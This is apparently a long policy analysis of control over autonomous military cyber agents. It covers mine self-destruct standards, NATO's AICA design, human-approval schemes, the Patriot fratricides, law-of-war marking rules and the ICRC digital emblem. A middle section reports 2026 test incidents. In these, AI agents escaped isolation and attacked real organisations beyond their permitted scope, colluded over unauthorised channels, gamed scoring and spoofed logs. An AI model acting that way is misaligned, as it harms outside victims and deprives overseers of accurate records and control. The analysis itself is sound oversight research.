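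The two mechanisms complement each other because they fail in different ways. Self-destruction depends on an event, such as a timer setting off a charge, whereas a battery runs down even if everything else in the mine is broken. But a mine with a flat battery still contains explosive, so the rule allows up to 990 of these dangerous objects to remain in the ground. The standard also does nothing to limit harm during the first 30 days, when all 10,000 mines may be live.

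To be 95% confident that a design meets the stricter limit of one in 1,000, testers would need a trial of about 3,000 mines with none still working after 120 days. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, a trial of that size would have about a 5% chance of finding no working mines, because 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. For the 10% limit, 29 mines would be enough. The protocol does not prescribe a trial for either limit.

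It also leaves large gaps. Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand need not meet the standard if they are inside a marked area that troops fence off, monitor and clear before leaving. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need self-destruction or a similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible", and no percentages apply. States could defer the requirements for older anti-personnel mines for up to nine years after the protocol entered into force. *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that the government controlling the territory is responsible for clearing the mines, so a country that never laid a mine may have to clear those whose mechanisms failed.

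A similar standard for cyber agents would be useful. It might require that no more than one copy in 1,000 can still act a week after the mission. But a percentage offers little protection if an agent copies itself many times. If a program reached 100,000 computers, as Stuxnet did, 100 copies could remain active without breaking the rule. The standard should also limit the number of copies.

Software also fails differently from hardware. Each mine has its own fuse and battery, so many defects affect only one mine or one batch. Copies of a program share the same code, so a mistake in the expiry routine may keep every copy running. Testing 3,000 identical copies on identical computers would reveal little more than testing one. Testers would have to vary the conditions, for instance by setting the clock wrong or interrupting the agent while it deletes itself.

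The closest equivalent in software to a battery running down is a permission that expires after a short time, leaving the agent unable to act unless its base renews it. This protects well against a forgotten agent, but it requires regular contact, which brings back the risk of detection. An end date fixed before launch avoids that contact but relies on a clock that an enemy may control. An agent could use both and stop at whichever limit it reaches first.

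### A NATO design for cyber-defence agents

In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019) tried to combine many of these safeguards in one design. The work came from a NATO research group, and Guarino was a co-author. A reference architecture is a general plan that different manufacturers can follow. This one describes an agent that runs on the computers of a military vehicle or drone and fights hostile software there. Because the agent is defensive, it works mostly on computers that its own side controls.

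The agent observes its surroundings, identifies the situation, plans possible responses, selects one and carries it out. It stores its goals separately from its plans. When it selects a response, it checks each proposal against those goals and practical constraints, and removes any steps that do not fit. It may take destructive actions, such as deleting a program, only on the computer that hosts it and under the rules of engagement. It may copy itself only to another friendly computer, and only in exceptional conditions that people have specified.

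The design lets a human or automated controller observe, direct and change the agent. In one example, a program behaves suspiciously inside a sandbox, a sealed area for testing software, and the agent asks its command post whether to delete the program. If an authenticated reply arrives, the agent checks whether it can carry out the order. If it can, it answers "will do", makes a plan, acts and reports the result. Otherwise, it explains why it cannot. If no reply arrives, the agent decides for itself whether to delete the program.

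That choice is defensible for this agent because hostile software may be disabling the vehicle while the agent waits, and the damage from a wrong decision should stay on a friendly computer. Kott and colleagues admit that the agent could break important software, and would weigh this risk against the deaths the enemy might cause if the agent did nothing. The same default would be much harder to defend for an offensive agent, because its mistakes would harm outsiders and waiting would often mean only missing an opportunity.

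The controller must be able to verify that each agent is genuine and unaltered, and the agents must be able to verify this about each other. The design uses a protected chip that measures the agent's software when the computer starts, so that another machine can check the result remotely. This check does not protect against an attack on software that is already running. An enemy could also add a false agent to the group to influence its goals, or take over a real one and use it to teach the others something false. The design calls for monitoring how agents behave as well as checking their keys, but leaves trusted learning to further research.

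The paper's list of research challenges also includes how and why to overrule an agent's goals, what its fail-safe process should be, and whether anyone can validate the knowledge it acquires. Training changes an agent, so the trained version needs new certification. The paper also leaves open whether learning should ever be able to alter the original goal.

The roadmap has three phases lasting eight or nine years in total. The first covers planning, the second adaptive learning, and the third human interaction and trustworthiness. That order makes sense for researchers who want a working prototype, but it would be bad for a military that wanted to use the agent as soon as each phase was finished, because the agent would be able to plan and learn before anyone had worked out how people should control it.

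### Human approval and the objection from speed

Approval means that a system may not attack until a person agrees, whereas a supervised system may attack unless someone intervenes.

The argument for having a human approve each attack is particularly strong in cyberspace. Whether an attack meets the requirements of distinction and proportionality often depends on how people use a shared system, which software judges poorly. Deciding whether to use force against another state, or whether an enemy has used it, also involves political judgment. An agent that strikes back may hit the wrong country, because attackers can make an operation appear to come from somewhere else. Human approval lets someone with authority consider these issues before an attack, and makes an identifiable person answerable for the decision.

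There is also an ethical argument that a machine deciding to kill a person treats that person as an object, even if the law permits the attack. The argument applies to the few cyber operations likely to kill, but hardly to one that shuts down an unattended radar.

The main objection is speed. In *Cyber C2* (2024), the Australian defence scientists Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues argue that cyberspace is hard to command because it is extremely varied, easy to change and very fast. It can be too varied for anyone to understand the whole system, and a small change can have dramatic effects. A commander may therefore have too little time to decide, and may not understand the situation even with more time. An agent that asked for approval every ten seconds would send its operator 360 requests an hour, too many for anyone to consider properly.

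Tired or badly trained people tend to accept what a computer recommends, which is known as automation bias. They may feel that the computer made the choice. Approval given this way delays the decision and puts a person's signature on it, but adds no human judgment. Operators need training, a clear explanation of each request and enough time to refuse it.

The objection that human approval takes too long is much stronger for defence than for attack. A defensive agent may have only seconds before hostile software spreads. But staff planning to shut down an airfield's radars at 4 a.m. choose the time themselves and may prepare for weeks, so they can usually wait a few minutes for someone to approve the attack. Supervision causes no delay, but it works only if the operator can notice a mistake and intervene before the damage happens. An operator could not do so if an agent wiped a controller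 in half a second.

### Approval by class of action or expected harm

A military could require approval for some classes of action and not for others. In a scheme from the 2017 NATO workshop, which its authors adapted from research on aircraft cockpits, the class depends partly on how much radio contact is possible:

1. The agent performs reflexes at once. It may not report them, and the operator cannot override them.
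2. It performs certain routines when it receives an order. If no order can arrive, it follows a default that the operator knows beforehand and can override when contact allows.
3. For decisions that require outside information, it has to wait. One example is satellite data on a missile target beyond the horizon.
4. If it cannot deal with a situation, it hands the task to another agent or a person.

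For the agent sent against the radars, checking whether a computer matches the target description could be a reflex. Shutting down a matching radar program between four and six could be a routine, with inaction as the default. Opening a breaker on a shared power system would have to wait for confirmation that no hospital depends on it.

This scheme suits interrupted communications, but its classes reflect what the agent needs to know rather than how much harm it could do, so a designer could make a destructive action a reflex. A threshold of expected harm addresses this by letting the agent act alone below a certain level and requiring approval above it.

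Suppose the threshold is 0.05 expected civilian deaths. An action with a 1% chance of killing one person has an expected toll of 0.01, so the agent may proceed. But an action with a 0.1% chance of killing 20 people would also pass, with an expected toll of 0.02, although most commanders would want to know about it. The rule therefore needs a second limit, on the worst plausible result. It also needs a limit for the whole mission, because 100 actions with an expected toll of 0.01 each add up to one expected death.

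A harm threshold above which an agent must ask for approval is unreliable if the agent estimates the harm itself. An agent that does not know a hospital depends on a controller will underestimate the harm and proceed without asking. People should therefore assess each class of action beforehand by its worst plausible effect in that network, and treat unfamiliar systems as above the threshold. The agent then has to recognise which class an action belongs to, which is usually easier than predicting the consequences.

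The right degree of control also depends on the setting. Staff could approve a narrow class of reversible actions once and let the agent carry them out in an isolated military network they know well. On the open internet, or on infrastructure that civilians use, a person should approve each attack. A defensive agent that quarantines a file on its own side's computer can usually work under supervision, since an operator can restore the file. If the agent needs approval and cannot reach anyone, it should not attack.

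## Do autonomous systems stay within the limits they are given?

In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft, although its operators could have stopped it. The system mostly worked within its settings, but the settings were wrong. AI agents under test in 2026, by contrast, attacked companies and people outside the limits their testers had set. A commander has to guard against both kinds of failure, and a precaution against one may not prevent the other.

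### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In *Patriot Wars*, the army psychologist John Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on air defence to describe the Patriot missile system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, the Patriot batteries' job was to shoot down ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

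On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer identified such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including not answering an electronic request for identification. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from anywhere in the world. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq, because they were broad enough to also fit a landing aircraft.

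The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. They requested identification, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that its crew could not see. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted identification codes, but nobody had loaded these into the battery's equipment. Some of the battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so its crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both airmen. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

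The board listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, but it meant that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. A human crew launched the missile, with almost nothing to check the computer's output against.

US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the aircraft's faulty identification equipment. The Pentagon news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command found the missile crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules themselves as a contributing factor, along with the missile criteria, the training and the planning of air routes. The British list is more useful to anyone designing a weapon, because identification equipment will fail again and a safe system has to allow for that.

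After the Tornado's loss, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so that people could check again before anything fired. According to Hawley, this precaution contributed to the next accident. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare, but a battery in automatic mode fires once its launchers are ready. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

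Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. It says two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident as their reports matched. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley, who helped the army study the accidents, explains more than the summary, which did not say how a jet could look like a much faster missile. But he wrote his account 14 years later. The two also seem to differ on blame. Hawley reports that an army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, while Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both can be true if the command rejected the board's advice.

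### What the inquiries recommended

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, considered the Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles. The batteries engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably destroyed every one. They also wrongly shot down about one in 20,000 of the roughly 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Hawley counts eleven engagements in all, so 18% of them hit friendly aircraft. A tank-hunting drone in a valley full of trucks has the same difficulty, because even if it rarely mistakes a truck for a tank, those mistakes can make up a large share of its attacks.

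The board found that the Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a massive missile attack, but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The board recommended repairing the encrypted identification system, which had already performed poorly in exercises, sharing more data between air-defence systems, and giving operators more oversight and control. The British inquiry recommended closer coordination between air route planners and the crews who fly the routes. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry added an identification check for every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of identification failure.

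Hawley doubts that more supervision is enough, because people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. A general asked him how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley also thinks that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The Army began teaching crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications, but as of 2017 training was still not much longer, and similar mistakes still happened in tests when events did not follow the script. The Air Force took over the authority to approve every Patriot shot, though Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for approval.

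### The attack on Hugging Face

Unlike a Patriot battery, an AI agent with a broad goal and hacking skills might attack an unrelated target, such as a bank, because doing so would help it achieve its goal. Some agents did something like this in July 2026.

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models got out of their isolated test environment and onto the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was the main driver, and the models were running with reduced safeguards.

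METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's request. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes communicated over an unauthorised channel. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR counted more than 70,000 messages and about 700 agents that took part in the attack.

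According to early accounts, the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring program worked. In either case, they attacked Hugging Face because it seemed useful for reaching their goal, although nobody had listed the company as a target. An agent told to keep an airfield's radars off would be making the same kind of choice if it attacked the electricity company to do so.

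A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes an agent that judged another agent's activity malicious and decided not to take part. But about 700 of the 1,200 agents did take part, so an operator could not have relied on the agents to restrain each other.

Two of the usual safeguards, isolation and record-keeping, worked poorly. OpenAI had placed a limit outside the agents' own software by isolating them from the internet, but the isolation was itself a computer system, and these agents were good at finding flaws in such systems. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed. An investigator who relies on an agent's own records may therefore be reading a false account produced for the scorer.

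Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. The behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack on Hugging Face, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). The outside investigators could say less about that period because OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI to explain how the behaviour began.

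### Anthropic's three breaches and the British tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had reached the internet from, or while interacting with, test environments run by outside parties. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have gone online and found six affected runs, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*.

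A misconfigured test was partly to blame, since the targets should have been fictional. A model that attacks a real company while believing it to be part of an exercise has made a factual mistake, much like the Patriot. But Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the three models involved each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. The same test error can therefore lead to different conduct, so an armed force that replaced the model inside an agent would have to test the agent again.

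The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. In 122 runs with seven models, it found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. The actions targeted real people and organisations. All the attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real harm, according to the technical paper that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog.

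AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. None of them broke out of a sandbox. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to prevent the misuse of a model for hacking. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not state how the agents were allowed to use the internet. AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

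So the order had a gap, like a target list that does not cover the machines an agent meets on the way. A more careful order might have prevented some of the 19 actions, but a human tester would hardly have taken permission to download tools as permission to target strangers. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the most serious case was AISI's clearest example yet of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to. AISI is unsure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

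For an agent on a mission, noticing a departure from orders quickly matters more than responding quickly. AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, but the unsanctioned activity took place over several days, so the earliest actions may have gone unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic found its three breaches only when it reviewed old transcripts.

### The September simulation

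On 28 September, AISI reported results for GPT-6 Astra, the successor to Sol. It tested the agents entirely in simulation, again with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. A pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The simulated victims were people who maintain open-source software.

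OpenAI had reached a more favourable conclusion in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which describes the newer model as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. One piece of evidence was a simulation of internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew 34 serious flags for misconduct in 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol, according to the security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

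These results are compatible because the tests measured different things. Most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI's agents were in a cyber test with the filters off. AISI's percentage also counts completed attacks, so it depends on ability as well as inclination. Suppose both models attempted such an attack in 40% of runs, an invented figure, and Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in only 16%. The results would be almost the same as AISI's, even though neither model was more inclined to leave its scope. If the real attempt rates were similar to these, Astra would be no less obedient than Sol, but its disobedience would do more damage. A military that upgrades an agent should expect this even if the developer has made real progress on obedience.

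The published rates vary enormously:

| Test | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review | 6 affected runs out of 141,006 | 0.004% |
| OpenAI's simulation of Astra | 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks | 0.06% |
| AISI, July | 10 runs with unsanctioned actions out of 122 | 8% |
| AISI, September, Sol | Completed out-of-scope attacks | 6.3% |
| AISI, September, Astra | Completed out-of-scope attacks | 29.2% |

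A commander who sent out 100 agents would expect no incidents at the first rate and 29 at the last. Neither figure is a forecast, because Anthropic searched a huge collection of runs, and in most of them the model may have had no reason to go online. In July, AISI counted failed attempts too, and one model was responsible for nine of its ten affected runs. Such rates are useful mainly for comparing models in the same test or showing that a failure is possible.

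### Human approval in the 2025 espionage campaign

Nobody in these tests wanted the agents to attack outsiders, but the operators behind a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 did. The company assessed them to be a Chinese state-sponsored group. They used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. TechTalks' *How Anthropic discovered and blocked an AI-orchestrated cyber attack* (2025) puts the share of the work that was automated at 80 to 90%.

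People made the remaining decisions, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). They chose the targets and then intervened at a few points where the operation was about to escalate. They approved the move from examining a target to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen login details to go further into a network, and made the final decision about which data to take.

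This is approval by class of action, and it was fast enough for a campaign against dozens of targets. So attackers seem to have time for human approval, at least in espionage.

But the operators had to base their decisions on Claude's reports, which often overstated its findings. Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes claimed to have working login details when they did not work, or presented public information as a discovery. Having to check its results slowed the operators down. A commander could likewise check an agent's claim that a controller is purely military before approving an attack on it, but only with a second source of information, which the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado did not have.

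The campaign is weaker evidence on whether the agent kept to its orders. Anthropic could see how the operators used its model, but the operators have never published their plans or complaints. The developer's own limit did fail, because the operators manipulated Claude into helping with work that Anthropic trains it to refuse. An agent can therefore obey its operators while breaking its developer's rules.

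### How far this applies to military agents

No armed force has published comparable figures for its own cyber agents. The 2026 cases involved commercial models, mostly in tests, with some safeguards off and some environments misconfigured. A military agent might be much narrower. Its makers could leave out functions it does not need, train it for one kind of network and test it for longer. It might not use a language model. Stuxnet could not have behaved like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because it could not choose new targets.

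Commercial safeguards may be less relevant to a military than to ordinary customers. OpenAI argues in its technical report that the guardrails it uses for released products would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. But filters meant to stop hacking would also obstruct a cyber command, which wants its agent to hack, so a test with those filters off is closer to military use than a test with them on. The command would need a filter that allowed an attack on an airfield's radar computers but stopped the same attack on a hospital's computers. That filter would have to distinguish between the two, which is the hardest part of specifying a target.

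Military missions also lack some of the conditions that helped in 2026. The testers owned the computers on which the agents ran, could read the agents' transcripts and could shut the agents down. The commander of a silent agent in an enemy's network has none of these advantages. If the agent attacked a company in a third country, the company might notice before the commander did.

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* used "loss of control" in a broader sense, for hypothetical cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. About 100 experts wrote the report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They disagreed widely about how likely this was, but largely agreed that the AI systems of the time were not capable of it. METR's warnings in 2026 were more concrete. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges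 independent root cause investigations*, METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and it urged the companies to log such cases and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

Nothing that happened in 2026 meets the 2025 definition, since people regained control each time. But the incidents make the warnings harder to dismiss as purely theoretical. Agents escaped isolation, cooperated without permission and falsified records, all of which would make it harder to regain control of a more capable system. The likelihood of a permanent loss of control remains a matter of judgement, because no one can calculate it from six runs or from 122.

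The narrower claim, that a commander cannot assume a capable agent will stay within its scope just because the order describes that scope or because the agent stayed within it in ordinary work, is well supported. Only the owners of military agents can find out whether those agents do better, by running them many times against realistic networks and counting every departure from orders, including failed attempts. A repository of failures like the one in the Senate committee's draft bill, but for cyber agents and classified if necessary, would give the people who approve missions more to work from than the experience of commercial laboratories.

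## What identification marks does the law of war already require?

The law of war already requires marks on some fighters, buildings and weapons, and these marks serve different purposes. A uniform shows who is a fighter, a red cross protects whoever bears it, and a serial number helps investigators trace a weapon to its source. If a stray military cyber agent attacks a company, the company may notice the damage long before it learns who caused it. Only a tracing mark would help it find out, and the rules on tracing marks have the most gaps.

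### Uniforms, warships and aircraft

Fighters must distinguish themselves from civilians, normally by wearing a uniform. Under the Third Geneva Convention of 1949, members of a militia outside the regular army qualify as prisoners of war only if the militia has a responsible commander, carries its arms openly, wears a fixed sign recognisable at a distance, and obeys the laws of war. An enemy can spare civilians only if it can tell them apart from fighters, and when fighters dress as civilians, soldiers start to suspect all civilians.

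The sign also benefits the person who wears it. A captor may not prosecute a uniformed soldier merely for fighting, but may try a soldier caught spying in civilian clothes. The First Additional Protocol of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, relaxes the rule for situations such as guerrilla war, where a fighter cannot always stand out from civilians. The fighter then need only carry arms openly during the engagement and while visible to the enemy when deploying for it. The United States has not joined the protocol, partly because of this exception.

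At sea, the mark shows that a government is responsible for the ship. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship of a state's armed forces that bears external marks of its nationality and has a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. Only warships may attack or capture other ships on a state's behalf, a rule that grew out of the abolition of privateering in 1856. An uncrewed boat can easily carry the marks, but lawyers disagree about whether it meets the crew requirement.

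Military aircraft must also show their nationality and military character. The draft Hague Rules of Air Warfare of 1923 require marks that are visible from above, below and each side and that nobody can alter in flight. Governments never adopted the draft as a treaty, but air forces largely follow this part. A warship may approach under a false flag if it shows its true one before opening fire, but the draft forbids false marks on aircraft altogether because crews cannot repaint them just before an attack.

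The law of war has no general rule requiring identification marks on tanks or missiles. Armies mark their tanks mainly so that their own side does not shoot them. A military drone needs a national mark, but the missile it fires does not, because the law mostly requires marks on the people and craft that fight, not on what they fire. If a cyber agent is more like the missile than the drone, these rules offer no precedent for marking it.

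### Feigned protection and lawful ruses

The 1977 protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading enemies to believe that the law entitles them to protection, or requires them to protect someone else, with the intention of betraying that trust. Examples are pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. A separate rule bans improper use of the red cross emblem and its equivalents, whether or not anyone is hurt.

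Other tricks remain lawful, such as camouflage, dummy tanks, mock attacks and broadcasts of false information. These ruses exploit the enemy's military judgment, whereas perfidy exploits the enemy's willingness to obey the law. Soldiers who have lost friends to a false white flag may shoot the next person who holds up a real one, whereas wasting shells on a dummy tank only makes them more suspicious of tanks.

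The same distinction applies to computers. Staff may set up a decoy server that looks like an air-defence headquarters so that the enemy wastes time attacking it, but they may not put the red cross on the real headquarters' server. Disguises that claim no protection, such as enemy uniforms, fall between these cases. The protocol forbids using an enemy's flags, insignia or uniforms during an attack, or to shield or help military operations, but some states accept only the ban on use during an attack.

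### Marks on mines, small arms and explosives

| Item | What the mark contains | Who can read it | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines made since the amended mines protocol took effect | Country of origin, month and year of production, serial or lot number | Anyone who can safely examine the mine | The producer and the batch |
| Small arms and light weapons | Maker, country of manufacture and serial number, or a code that identifies the country. Where possible, also the country and year of import | Anyone can read the mark, but tracing the owner takes government records | The last recorded owner |
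| Plastic explosives | A chemical that gives off a detectable vapour | People with suitable detectors or trained dogs | To the explosive, but not to its maker |

The protocol that sets self-destruction limits for scattered mines also forbids using newly made mines without these marks. But a mine's mark names the country that produced it, which may not be the country that laid it. The protocol therefore requires the warring parties to record where they lay mines and to share those records when active hostilities end, and the records are better evidence of who laid a minefield than the marks are.

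The International Tracing Instrument of 2005, a political commitment adopted by UN member states rather than a treaty, covers small arms and light weapons. Governments promise to keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and most others, such as export records, for at least 20. An investigator who finds a rifle asks the country of manufacture who bought it, then asks the buyer's government what happened to it next, and continues until the records run out. A government may refuse to answer on national security grounds.

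Tracing can work well even in a war. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, reported in 2017 that it had traced an anti-tank weapon from a factory in the European Union to the United States, then to a party in the Syrian war and then to Islamic State in Iraq. The journey took about two months. The trace exposed a leak in the supply chain, but the mark could not show who had fired the weapon or ordered the attack. One success is also little evidence of how often traces fail.

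The 1991 convention on plastic explosives requires manufacturers to add one of a few listed chemicals that airport equipment can detect. Governments negotiated it after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 and killed 270 people. The chemicals don't identify an explosive's source, because different manufacturers use the same ones. Switzerland separately requires explosives to contain coded particles that identify the manufacturer, so a tracing mark was technically possible, but the convention does not require one.

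### What the Tallinn Manual says about computers and code

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* of 2017 is the best-known guide to how existing international law applies to cyber operations. A group of legal experts wrote it at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre, and it is not legally binding. The experts found no duty to mark websites, internet addresses or other computer facilities that a military uses. But disguising such a facility as civilian could be perfidious if the aim were to kill or injure an enemy.

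They did not exempt soldiers who carry out cyber operations from wearing a distinctive sign, though they thought the duty to carry arms openly had little application. *The application of the principle of distinction in the cyber context*, which gives a Chinese perspective, calls both requirements impractical. A uniform still helps a cyber operator whom the enemy captures, but it doesn't help the owner of a damaged computer, who sees only the program.

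Under the manual, parties should take all feasible measures to identify the computers and data of medical units, including with electronic markings, but a hospital keeps its protection even if it is unmarked.

The experts disagreed about what counts as misusing a protective sign online. Some thought the ban covered only the recognised signs, such as a copy of the red cross on a website. Others would extend it to anything people reasonably rely on when they grant protection, such as an email address at the Red Cross's domain. The broader reading fits the purpose of the ban better, because a program that selects what to spare is more likely to check a domain name than a picture.

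A majority also thought that deceiving a machine could be perfidy. In their example, an attacker kills an enemy commander by sending the commander's pacemaker a signal that appears to come from a legitimate medical source. Critics reply that this betrays no one's confidence, because a pacemaker cannot have any. Liivoja and Väljataga point out that the manual's definitions allow for software agents and worms that operate autonomously, but that the manual does not examine the implications.

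No known treaty requires an identification mark on a cyber weapon. The mines protocol covers munitions on or near the ground, the tracing instrument covers portable weapons that fire projectiles, and the 1991 convention covers explosives, so software fits none of their definitions. Guarino suggests that a treaty might require marks in an agent's code, which would therefore be a new duty.

### How the Red Cross digital emblem works

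The mark closest to use in cyberspace is a protective digital emblem for medical services and the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which the ICRC has worked on with researchers since 2020. The leading design, the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key.

Suppose a hospital wants to protect the server that holds its patient records. It signs a statement that lists the server's domain name or internet address and the dates when the emblem is valid. An authority, such as a government, signs an endorsement confirming that the signing key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may use the emblem. The hospital then publishes both, for example in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names and addresses. An attacker's software can look them up, check the signatures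 and dates, and leave the server alone.

The endorsement is essential because anyone can generate keys and signatures, as the emblem's designers explained in a post for the ICRC (2021). *ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026) strongly recommends rejecting an emblem whose only support is a signature from a key the checker has no reason to trust. An attacker may distrust an endorsement from the enemy's own government, but several authorities can endorse the same hospital.

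No international body would approve each digital emblem. D'Cunha and Vignati, two ICRC advisers, compare this with the physical emblem, which the competent authority on each side already controls. They also want attackers to be able to check a digital emblem without the bearer noticing, just as a pilot can look at a red cross on a roof. If bearers could detect these checks, an army could use emblems to warn it of an approaching attack.

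The bearer must also be able to remove the emblem, because it may attract attackers who want to hurt hospitals. *DIEM Use Cases and Requirements* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, says that nobody should be able to tell after removal that the emblem was ever there.

A crime is harder to prove when an emblem can be checked secretly and removed. After an attack, a hospital might show that its emblem was available at the time, if someone had kept a record. It could not show that the attacker had looked at the emblem, because the design keeps checks secret. The attacker could therefore still plead ignorance, although a court could answer that it should have checked. Philippe Stoll of the ICRC made a stronger claim in Swissinfo's *How do the Geneva conventions work in a cyber war?*, saying that attackers will no longer be able to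 plead ignorance.

Signatures also do not prevent every abuse. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) describes how someone might copy an emblem onto unauthorised devices, or route an unprotected device's traffic through a protected one. It proposes instead that a secure part of each device's processor generate fresh proof of protection. This would make copying harder, but hospitals would need suitable processors with the system already installed, and many have old equipment.

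Abuse of an emblem may be especially hard to notice when the attacker is a machine. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), which proposes an emblem that autonomous weapons could read, gives the example of a drone that spares a target because it displays the emblem. The drone may have so little contact with its base that its operators never learn of the decision, so nobody checks whether the target was entitled to the emblem. If armies suspect that such abuse is common, they will set their drones to ignore emblems.

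### Trials and standards in 2026

The digital emblem has reached the prototype stage. A 2025 NATO cyber defence centre exercise with about 240 participants from 40 nations used a prototype called ADEM, according to the slides *Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025). The slides give no results, so they do not show whether any attacking team turned back because of an emblem.

Several national Red Cross societies have also tested the prototype, which the ICRC presented in Geneva on 9 July 2026, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*. The presentation began a second phase of testing and refinement that will take several years. The partners include the Swiss and Saudi governments, Microsoft, and the British and Australian Red Cross societies, according to Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026). Nobody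 yet knows what an emblem will cost, and some hospitals may lack the money or skills to use one.

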